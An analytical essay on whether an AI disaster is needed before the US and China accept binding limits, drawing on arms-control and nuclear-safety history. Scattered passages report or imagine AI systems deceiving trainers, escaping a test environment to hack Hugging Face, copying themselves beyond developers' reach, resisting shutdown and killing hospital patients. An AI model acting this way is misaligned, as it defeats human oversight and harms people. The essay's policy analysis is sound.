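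Of the three cases, only gas warfare concerns weapons, and it produced the weakest result. Germany released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and by the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. Germany, France and other states had already renounced shells designed solely to spread suffocating gas, in a declaration at The Hague in 1899. The Germans at Ypres used cylinders instead and argued that the declaration did not cover them. The rivals had thus agreed on a limit without a catastrophe, but it failed when they went to war.

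The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it allowed states to make and stockpile them and did not set up inspections. Many members reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, which made the protocol little more than a promise not to use gas first. Italy had ratified it by 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975. The American chemical industry and the Army's own Chemical Warfare Service had lobbied against it in the 1920s, when memories of the gas attacks were still fresh. Enemies could hardly negotiate while the war lasted, which explains part of the ten-year gap before the protocol, but they took more than six years to agree on it after the armistice.

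The tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall in March 1967 and spilled well over 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, much of which reached British and French beaches. The UN's shipping agency held an emergency meeting within weeks. In 1969 governments adopted two conventions in response. One allowed a coastal state to act against a foreign ship that threatened to pollute its coast with oil, and the other made shipowners liable for damage from oil spills.

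MARPOL, the broader 1973 treaty on pollution from ships, is a less direct result of the spill. An older convention had restricted the dumping of oil since 1954, and MARPOL was largely about the oily waste that tankers routinely washed into the sea, which caused more pollution than accidents did. The treaty could take effect only after fifteen states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage had joined. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, with less than 1% of the world's tonnage. After another series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, a conference in 1978 made the treaty easier to join by letting states postpone its rules on chemicals. It took effect more than sixteen years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground.

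Disasters clearly influenced all three agreements, and the second round of tanker accidents is further evidence for the view. But countries can cooperate more easily on shipping than on many other issues. Common rules protect careful shipowners from cheaper, more careless competitors, and inspectors can count lifeboats in any port without learning military secrets. Even in shipping, disasters did not always lead to agreements. The French liner *La Bourgogne* sank in the Atlantic in 1898 with the loss of about 550 people, and no comparable convention followed. Only one of the three agreements, a protocol, limited weapons between rivals, and it let states keep all their stockpiles.

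### What would refute the view

If the view is right, the United States and China will accept no binding limits on dangerous AI while incidents remain small or disputed. After a large disaster that AI clearly caused, at least one of them should drop an objection that had blocked agreement, such as China's refusal to let outsiders examine model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a scenario, which it considers plausible but does not forecast. Countries jointly delete every copy of a dangerous AI system, recognise the episode as a warning shot, and agree to restrict the size of new training runs.

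Two outcomes would count against the view. If the United States and China agreed on binding limits without such a disaster, a catastrophe would not have been necessary. If a disaster passed Herger's threshold and investigators publicly traced it to AI, but neither government changed its position within about two years, a catastrophe would not have been enough. Two years is a reasonable deadline for a change of position because public attention fades quickly, though the treaty itself could take much longer. Al-Sibai reports in *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has pointed out that a treaty on nuclear tests took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI treaty that took that long might cover technology no longer in use.

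Herger's threshold is useful because he set it in advance and it measures harm. The essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests a different threshold, which is met when more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. A pollster could check this before any treaty existed, which avoids some of the circularity. But this second threshold measures the reaction to an incident, so it can't be used to decide beforehand which incidents should be enough.

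A weaker form of the prediction has already failed. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would wake up if it saw an AI lie to its creators or try to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Defenders can fairly reply that contrived experiments hurt nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That incident also fell far below Herger's threshold, but this defense becomes less convincing each time it is repeated.

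In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) calls the Chatham House argument too optimistic and fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not bring countries together. He agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues about the obstacles, which he describes as competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power. Unlike them, he expects both kinds of competition to continue after such a disaster.

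## The view that preparation matters more than the event

The AI executive who told Russell that a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" was the best hope chose an example that also supports the case for preparation. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months, but experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civilian nuclear power, had been working on much of the content since 1982. On this view, a shock mostly gets governments to adopt what somebody has already prepared, and without that preparation even a terrible event may not lead to a treaty.

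### Five conditions

Some writers on AI governance have compared past warning shots, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, to see which led to international agreements. They found that agreement was more likely under five conditions:

1. An institution already exists that has the expertise to draft rules and enough standing to bring rival governments together.
2. Attribution is clear, so nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
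3. The harm crosses borders and gives several governments a direct stake.
4. Politics are aligned, meaning that the governments whose consent matters have more reason to accept an agreement than to block it.
5. A solution is available, such as a draft text or a technical remedy.

The list overlaps with Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics, but it gives more weight to factors that matter between states. It is also only partly an argument for preparation, because whether harm crosses a border depends on the disaster, and how easily investigators can find the cause largely does too.

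The case for institutions depends on what the alternatives would have been in 1986. The Soviet Union had little reason to attend a conference called by the Western countries its fallout had reached, and it did not belong to the OECD's nuclear agency. But it and its rivals already belonged to the IAEA. The argument is that without the IAEA, states would have needed years to set up a forum, which is a guess, but a reasonable one.

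They are pessimistic about AI on several of these points. No international body has both technical knowledge of AI and comparable diplomatic standing. Attribution could also be harder than with fallout, which investigators can trace to a reactor. If an AI system disrupted financial markets, the fault might lie with the model, the firm that deployed it or someone who tampered with it.

### Whether people recognise the danger

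Preparation can also mean preparing the public. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an event works as a warning shot only if it gives people information they already believe would show AI to be dangerous, in a form they recognise quickly, and points to a sensible next step. Most of the persuading therefore happens before the event.

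She illustrates this with an invented disaster. An AI system that controls machines in intensive care decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Others start a debate about end-of-life care.

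The story shows how attribution might fail, but not how likely that is. Elmore also gives a real example. She says people who worked on AI safety used to agree that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic saw something like this in an experiment, experts argued over whether it was really what they had feared, and development continued. This is decent evidence that even specialists may disagree about what a warning means. It is weaker evidence about a disaster with thousands of victims, since nobody was hurt in the experiment.

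Being prepared does not guarantee a sensible response either. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. AI companies would have proposals ready too. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the companies might argue that the world needed better AI for defence, and sooner.

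One reader of Elmore's essay, who posted as Jack_S, agreed with much of it but thought that campaigners who expect sudden opportunities rather than slow progress should keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid statements that damage their credibility today, and get to know officials before asking them for anything. Elmore accepted these suggestions, which are closer to what the IAEA's experts did before Chernobyl than to educating the public.

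### Three Mile Island: reform at home

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened Americans, and about 140,000 people left the area, although the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission tightened its supervision and changed the rules on emergency planning, operator training and control room design.

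In October 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter recommended that the nuclear industry set its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, the companies had founded an institute to do so, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. The institute inspected plants and compared their performance, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators.

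Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own plants, but the accident produced no treaty. No dangerous radiation had reached another country, and the United States could correct the faults by itself.

The IAEA responded with voluntary measures. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by auditors working for the US Congress, describes how the agency shifted its attention from reactor design to how people ran the reactors. From 1982 it offered to send teams of experienced plant managers, at a government's invitation, to spend about three weeks at a reactor and write a confidential report. In 1983 it began collecting reports of safety incidents. The United States, where the accident had happened, already used a similar system at the OECD and did not join the IAEA's until August 1986.

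### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

According to GAO, the United States tried and failed between 1981 and 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on helping one another in a nuclear emergency. Many governments thought a convention would intrude on matters they regulated at home, and they were content with guidelines. The IAEA published two non-binding sets, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), the second of which covered warning neighbouring countries.

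The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted there had been an accident only after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation two days later. By then radioactive material had spread over much of Europe. There was also clearly no system for requesting help. About four days after the explosion, Soviet employees of the IAEA unofficially asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that could hold radioactive dust to the ground.

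On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two draft conventions, one on notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members approved them on 26 September. The notification convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention the following February. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

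The experts needed less than four weeks partly because they could borrow from the 1985 guidelines. The guidelines covered actual or possible releases of radioactive material that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" to others. The convention uses the same phrase and almost the same definition. Both list similar information to share, such as the nature and time of the accident, the weather, the results of monitoring and any steps to protect the public.

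The comparison with 1981–84 also shows how much the accident mattered. The IAEA and the idea of a convention already existed then, and the United States was in favour, but too few other governments were. GAO credits Chernobyl with changing their minds. The Soviet Union had taken part in the meeting behind the 1985 guidelines, though not actively according to an IAEA official, but had not followed them. Its silence gave other governments a concrete reason to turn voluntary guidelines into legal duties.

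#### What the conventions require and leave out

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to immediately tell the IAEA and any state that may be affected about an accident whose radiation could matter across a border. The country must then send them the information they need to protect people, and answer their questions as far as is reasonably practicable. Every member must have a contact point that is available at all hours.

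The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a country ask any other member for help. The member asked must promptly decide and say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Members must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available. The country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory.

Neither convention requires anyone to make a reactor safer. The duty to notify also depends partly on the judgement of the country that had the accident. France and Italy worried that a government could decide that a release was not significant and keep quiet, much as Moscow had. American officials replied that a fixed numerical threshold would need instant calculations from poor data and might delay warnings.

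The states with nuclear weapons did not want to reveal secrets about minor accidents involving those weapons. The convention therefore allows, but does not require, members to report accidents outside its main definition, although all five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. Countries may also opt out of its dispute settlement procedures.

Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted much more, and proposed binding safety standards with inspectors to check compliance. The IAEA had already published 60 codes and guides on reactor safety, but in a 1983 survey only nine of the countries that replied had formally endorsed them or used them as legal requirements. The United States and many others opposed a binding system as expensive, impractical and an infringement of sovereignty. The US government also feared that countries would settle on the lowest standard they could all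 accept.

Governments agreed on the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl and after seven expert meetings that began in 1992. It sets general safety duties, and members review one another's national reports, but it does not require inspections. Chernobyl had quickly led to rules for responding to accidents, but these rules for preventing them took longer and were much looser.

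### Fukushima: a plan and a declaration

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. By then the IAEA's members had a safety treaty as well as an institution. In June the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, told a ministerial meeting that "business as usual" was impossible. His proposals included mandatory safety reviews by foreign experts and inspections of a tenth of the world's plants within three years.

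By September those proposals had become an action plan that the IAEA could carry out only with each country's consent. Energy Daily reported that diplomats mainly blamed American pressure. According to *'Too weak'* (Kimball, 2011), China, India, Pakistan and Russia also supported the weaker version and wanted national governments to remain in charge of safety. Germany, which had decided to close all its reactors, complained that the plan was vague and voluntary but voted for it along with the other 34 board members.

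Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety under which new plants "shall" be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid releases causing long-term contamination. The same objectives would apply to existing plants, so that their owners could identify and make suitable improvements, which could be expensive.

In 2014 two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on Switzerland's proposal. The participants then decided to work by consensus, but concluded when they met in February 2015 that they could not reach it. IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland* (2015) contains the Vienna Declaration that they adopted instead. The declaration sets out similar aims, but as principles to guide governments "as appropriate", and calls for improvements to old plants that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

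Diplomats told Nasralla (2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*) that the United States and Russia had opposed the amendment. Opponents said that ratification would take too long and delay improvements. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought that some governments could hardly have got an amendment through their parliaments and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants. Swissinfo reported that the United States also worried the amendment would make it seem less serious about safety than Europe. Wanner still accepted the declaration because opponents could have refused to ratify anything stricter, he told his agency, ENSI.

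The European Union did make binding rules. *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety* (Bundesumweltministerium, 2015), a summary by Germany's environment ministry, explains that in July 2014 the EU added technical safety requirements to its nuclear law for the first time, including an objective that applies to improvements at existing plants. EU governments can pass such laws by a qualified majority, so one or two reluctant countries cannot stop them the way the United States and Russia could stop binding rules in Vienna.

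Most of the material from Fukushima fell on Japan or blew out over the Pacific, which probably put less pressure on other governments than Chernobyl had. But the two conventions of 1986 and the Swiss amendment also required very different things, and rebuilding old reactors costs far more than warning a neighbour. Binding safety standards failed in the first year after both accidents, with the United States opposed each time, and by 2011 governments had already adopted the cheap measures.

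### Two crises that produced no rules

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The timing seemed to favour strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a protocol to verify compliance since 1995, and their chairman had circulated a complete compromise text of about 200 pages in spring 2001. It would have required members to declare important laboratories, accept visits to them and set up an organisation to run the system.

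The United States had rejected the text on 25 July, eight weeks before the first letters. Its officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. The attack did not change their position. On the last day of a review conference in December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the angry delegates suspended the meeting for a year. They resumed it in 2002 and agreed to hold annual discussions.

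The United States did respond to the anthrax letters of 2001 at home, where Congress tightened controls on dangerous germs and later set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and treatments. Nobody knew at the time who had sent the letters. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. He was a scientist at an American army laboratory and had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. An attack from within the country gave the United States little reason to think that inspecting foreign laboratories would have protected it.

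The NotPetya cyberattack did far more damage abroad. On 27 June 2017, it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and permanently scrambled their data. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx at $400 million and the shipping line Maersk at up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total above $10 billion. These figures are rough, and Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

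In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility. Both countries imposed sanctions, and the United States later brought criminal charges. No treaty on cyberattacks by states followed. Days before NotPetya, a group of government experts at the UN had failed to agree on how international law applies to such attacks, and any agreement would have needed Russia's participation. In 2024 the UN adopted a convention on cybercrime, but it covers cooperation against criminals and does not limit what states may do to one another.

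Those who think a missing catastrophe explains the lack of a binding AI agreement could fairly reply that neither crisis was big enough, since five deaths and $10 billion are well short of Herger's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of euros. But the size of the crises does not explain why the United States became more hostile to the biological weapons protocol after the anthrax letters.

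### The problem of hindsight

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Politics aligned | Solution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | For notification and assistance | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Partly | Not at the time | No | No | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Treaty text from 2013 |
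| NotPetya, 2017 | Partly | After eight months | Yes | No | No |

Chernobyl is the only case that meets all five conditions, and the only one that led to a treaty within a few years. But the main evidence that politics were aligned in 1986 is that governments signed the treaty. Aligned politics is also the only condition that by itself separates Chernobyl from all the other cases, so the list may fit the cases largely because this condition restates the result.

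Explanations based on preparation have a similar problem. International organisations produce so many reports and drafts that a historian can nearly always find one that resembles the eventual treaty. If no treaty follows, the historian can say that the groundwork was inadequate. Elmore's argument is open to the same objection, because any disaster that failed to persuade people could be taken as evidence that nobody had prepared them. In the comments on her essay, one reader quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who considers the idea of a warning shot "viciously circular".

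The best reply is that preparation leaves dated documents, so nobody has to infer from the treaty that the groundwork existed. The IAEA printed its notification guidelines in January 1985, fifteen months before Chernobyl, and anyone can compare them with the later convention. A sceptic can also look for drafts that were ready when a shock came and still failed, such as the biological weapons protocol.

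This reply supports only a modest version of the view. Dated documents show that preparation affected how quickly governments acted in 1986 and what they agreed to, but not that it decided whether they would agree. The American campaign of 1981–84 had failed without a disaster, and the protocol failed after an attack despite six years of negotiation. Slow drafting also cannot fully explain the Fukushima case. The Swiss text came more than two and a half years after the accident, but Amano had proposed mandatory reviews in June 2011, and governments removed them by September.

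For AI, a fair test of this view would require someone to record, before a disaster, which draft treaties, verification methods and institutions exist and which governments have publicly supported them. The view would be wrong if, after the disaster, the United States and China quickly adopted a treaty that nobody had drafted beforehand. It would also be doubtful if both had already endorsed a workable text and still refused to sign it after a severe disaster that AI had clearly caused.

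## The view that no catastrophe is needed and that waiting for one is dangerous

Both views above give a shock some part in producing a treaty. Other people think governments can and should reach one without a shock. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

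There are three separate arguments for acting early. Attention to the risks of AI might lead to an agreement without a disaster, states have sometimes limited weapons before a disaster happened, and a disaster might make agreement harder or come too late for an agreement to help.

### Attention without a disaster

According to one argument from 2026, most people would care about the risks of AI if they understood them, but are not paying attention. If so, events that kill nobody could be enough to change policy, such as a joint statement by well-known scientists, widespread job losses, or an incident like the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Supporters add that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026.

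The more original part of the argument is that AI might kill the politicians themselves. Officials who put off rules on oil tankers or reactors were unlikely to die as a result, so they could wait until public anger forced them to act. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, including heads of government, perhaps without any smaller disaster first. Leaders who believed this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power, which governments prepare for before any attack. On this account, nuclear weapons are a better comparison than oil spills or reactor accidents, because governments understood how powerful the weapons would be before anyone had exploded one.

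The comparison with war also supports the opposite conclusion, since governments that fear a rival usually arm themselves. The United States understood what an atomic bomb could do and built one, and its 1946 proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. A leader who fears for his life has a reason to want everybody to stop, but also a reason to finish first if he trusts his own engineers more than his rival's.

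Leaders would have to believe in the danger, too, and experts give them conflicting advice. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence. Some leaders are already worried enough that they called for a slower pace and more coordination at the UN in September 2026. Aguirre welcomed their calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

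A common objection is that people form beliefs about danger emotionally, after something visceral happens, and that abstract predictions rarely move them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes one such case. The writer found the arguments about extinction intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about them, and first felt the risk after the Hugging Face incident. This account supports both sides, because argument alone was not enough for the writer, but an incident short of a catastrophe was.

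Some who accept the objection reply that films, detailed scenarios or even video games could provide a visceral experience without a real catastrophe. Campaigners tried this in November 2017, when they showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, at the CCW talks in Geneva. Nine years later, the countries at those talks still could not agree to negotiate a ban.

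Deaths might not persuade doubters. A study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others brought together people who disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics put the chance at 0.1%. They expected to raise it only to 0.25% after AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They expected to raise it to 1% if an outside evaluator found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. These are guesses about their own future opinions, and forecasters may react more calmly than frightened legislators. Still, the guesses suggest that a convincing test result could matter more to some sceptics than a large death toll.

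*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban such systems. The bills are evidence that a ban can get onto the legislative agenda without a disaster on Herger's scale. But they are only bills, and the report came two months after the Hugging Face incident, so they do not show what argument alone can achieve.

### Treaties that came before any disaster

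The treaties on Antarctica (1959), outer space (1967), biological weapons (1972) and blinding lasers (1995) are the usual evidence that states can act early. Sceptics reply that the members mostly gave up things they did not much want. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) concluded from many historical cases that a weapon's military value affects states' willingness to limit it more than anything else does. In their view, bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon succeeded only because the rule was clear and the weapons would have been of little use there.

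Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. The sceptics are right that the signatories did not want weapons there, but several did want territory. Seven claimed parts of Antarctica, the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces had fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party. The treaty avoided settling these disputes by leaving every claim as it stood. But it did achieve something difficult on inspections. Each original member may inspect any other's stations at any time, and the Soviet Union accepted this while resisting intrusive inspections at home.

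The Outer Space Treaty fits the sceptics' account even better. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit and military bases from the moon. A bomb in orbit would have cost more than a missile on the ground and passed over its target only at certain times. The superpowers kept what they valued, including spy satellites and missiles that travel through space to their targets. In November 1967, the US defence secretary announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full orbit. He said this would not violate the treaty.

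It is also doubtful that the space treaty came before any shock. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in July 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The treaty's ban on orbital weapons repeats a UN resolution from 1963.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His government considered germs slow and unpredictable in battle, and it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. This supports the sceptics, but American trials in the 1960s had also suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over a large area. Poorer countries might one day copy such a cheap weapon, so the United States stood to gain if nobody had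 it.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, did want biological weapons. It joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

Moscow could do this because the convention relies on each member's own laws and, since 1987, on members' annual reports about themselves. Rivals agreed on a ban without a catastrophe, but it restrained only the country that had already stopped, not the one that wanted to continue. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with military AI, where a treaty without credible verification might also add little security.

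#### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for the current talks on autonomous weapons, because it is a protocol to the CCW, the convention under which those talks are held. Sweden and Switzerland proposed the ban in 1986, when most governments considered such weapons science fiction. The lasers had not caused a catastrophe, but the Red Cross evoked the horror of an earlier one by comparing them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two models for sale.

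Blinding lasers may already have had a victim, though one injury is not a catastrophe. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in one eye during the 1991 Gulf War.

According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, the United States was a leading opponent of the ban until 1 September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later the CCW's members adopted the protocol. Around the same time, the Pentagon cancelled a laser gun that clipped onto a rifle, on which the Army had spent $23 million and planned to spend $17 million more. A spokesman quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* said that the gun had little value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. The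 spokesman's assessment is good evidence for the sceptics, although the Pentagon had an obvious reason to belittle a weapon it was giving up.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, attributes the success of the ban on blinding lasers largely to its narrow scope. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and lasers that aim weapons, even if the aiming lasers blind someone by accident. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that soldiers could easily use dazzlers to permanently blind people on purpose.

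The political scientist Charli Carpenter disagreed about the lasers' value, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva that they had considerable military utility and that several countries had invested in them. One reader replied that the Pentagon was quite happy with the final wording, and another that the Pentagon had drafted the text itself.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* gives another reason why armies accepted a ban on blinding lasers. A blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so rich countries could not have kept the advantage for long. Military officials came to think they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. Nixon's government had a similar reason to give up biological weapons. A useful weapon can therefore be a good candidate for a ban if the states that have it expect others to get it soon.

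This reasoning could apply to AI systems that help people make biological weapons, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have them. It is much less persuasive for systems where a government expects to keep its lead. Crootof made a similar distinction in 2015, when she compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons. Of twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed, she thought only one, active campaigning by civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

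#### Limits on weapons that states valued

The best evidence for early restraint comes from treaties that campaigners cite less often. In 1922 five naval powers limited their battleships, the most prized weapons of the time, largely to avoid an expensive arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against ballistic missiles in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles that both had deployed. No single disaster explains any of the three treaties, although the 1922 one came soon after a world war.

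Scharre and Lamberth point out that complicated rules can work when only a few countries need to agree, as with the two Cold War treaties. They worry that AI is too widespread for this. The worry is more serious for ordinary military software than for the most advanced systems, which companies in very few countries can build. None of the three treaties lasted, and the naval limits expired after fourteen years. But together they are decent evidence that rivals can restrict weapons they value when an unrestricted race looks worse to both.

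### Sputnik and the danger of a faster race

Waiting for a disaster would be a poor plan if the disaster made agreement less likely. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes several ways this could happen. If a hostile state used AI to attack the power grid, people might blame that state and want better AI of their own. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, governments might be too busy with the disease to regulate AI, and might turn to AI companies for help. An impressive military use of AI would probably make other armies want the same thing.

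People also disagree about whom to blame for much smaller incidents. Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's negligence, and compares it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway hoping that one won't crash. Someone who agrees with him might want stricter rules for the company but see little need for a treaty on superintelligence.

The American reaction to Sputnik shows how a shock can speed up a race. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it alarmed many Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and passed a law to train more scientists and engineers. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled.

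The military response was just as quick. In December 1957 NATO agreed to station American nuclear missiles in Europe. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962, and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap". Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap existed, but he kept the flights secret, so he could not use the pictures to answer his critics. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

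Sputnik also helped arms control in some ways. Eisenhower responded by bringing a committee of scientists into the White House, and in 1958 its members advised him that inspectors could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Talks on a ban opened that October, and both superpowers stopped testing for almost three years. Sputnik had also flown over dozens of countries and none objected, which made spy satellites easier to accept later. The missile treaties of 1972 relied on such satellites for verification.

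The comparison with AI has limits because Sputnik was a rival's success. The closest equivalent would be a sudden Chinese lead in some alarming ability, which would probably make Americans want to catch up. An accident that mainly hurt the country that built the system might have the opposite effect.

### A disaster that nobody can undo

The most serious argument against waiting is that there may be no second chance. After Chernobyl, governments were still there to negotiate. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", meaning that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment and learn from. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it.

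A catastrophe might also become unavoidable before anyone notices. A system could already have copied itself beyond its developers' reach while everything still looked normal. A shock after that point might persuade every government that an agreement is needed and still come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first serious AI disaster has a 10% chance of being irreversible, and that a recoverable one has a 50% chance of leading to a treaty. If governments wait for that disaster, they get a treaty in 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5) and an irreversible disaster in 10%. In the other 45%, they suffer a recoverable disaster and get no treaty.

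Now suppose they first try to agree on a treaty that would prevent the disaster, with a 20% chance of success, and that failure does not affect what happens later. The chance of an irreversible disaster falls to 8% (0.8 × 0.1), and the total chance of a treaty rises to 56% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45). Trying early could backfire if it produced a weak agreement that convinced people the problem was solved. But in this example, trying early would make a treaty less likely overall only if it cut the later chance of success from 50% to below about 35%.

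The argument is less persuasive if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems would then cause smaller and more frequent accidents first. This has happened to some extent. By 2026, AI systems had deceived people in experiments and broken out of a test environment. It is much less certain that such warnings will become clear enough to act on before a system is too capable to stop.

### The moral objection

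Elmore has a simpler reason to reject the hope for a disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she writes that she is trying to prevent disasters, and that it would be callous to want one because it would make her job easier.

The executive who told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best hope could reply that he expected something worse otherwise. Preferring the smaller disaster would not be callous if those were the only two possibilities, but he ran a large AI company and could have argued publicly for limits. The people who died would also have had no say in that choice. It would be hard to tell their families that experts had known about the danger but assumed nobody would understand it until people died.

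The missing-catastrophe view could still be true, because a treaty might depend on a disaster even if everyone ought to dread one. The objection matters more for how people behave in the meantime. An engineer who believed that a small disaster would save lives would have less reason to report a flaw that could cause one, and a campaign that seemed to welcome deaths could lose the public's trust when it needed it.

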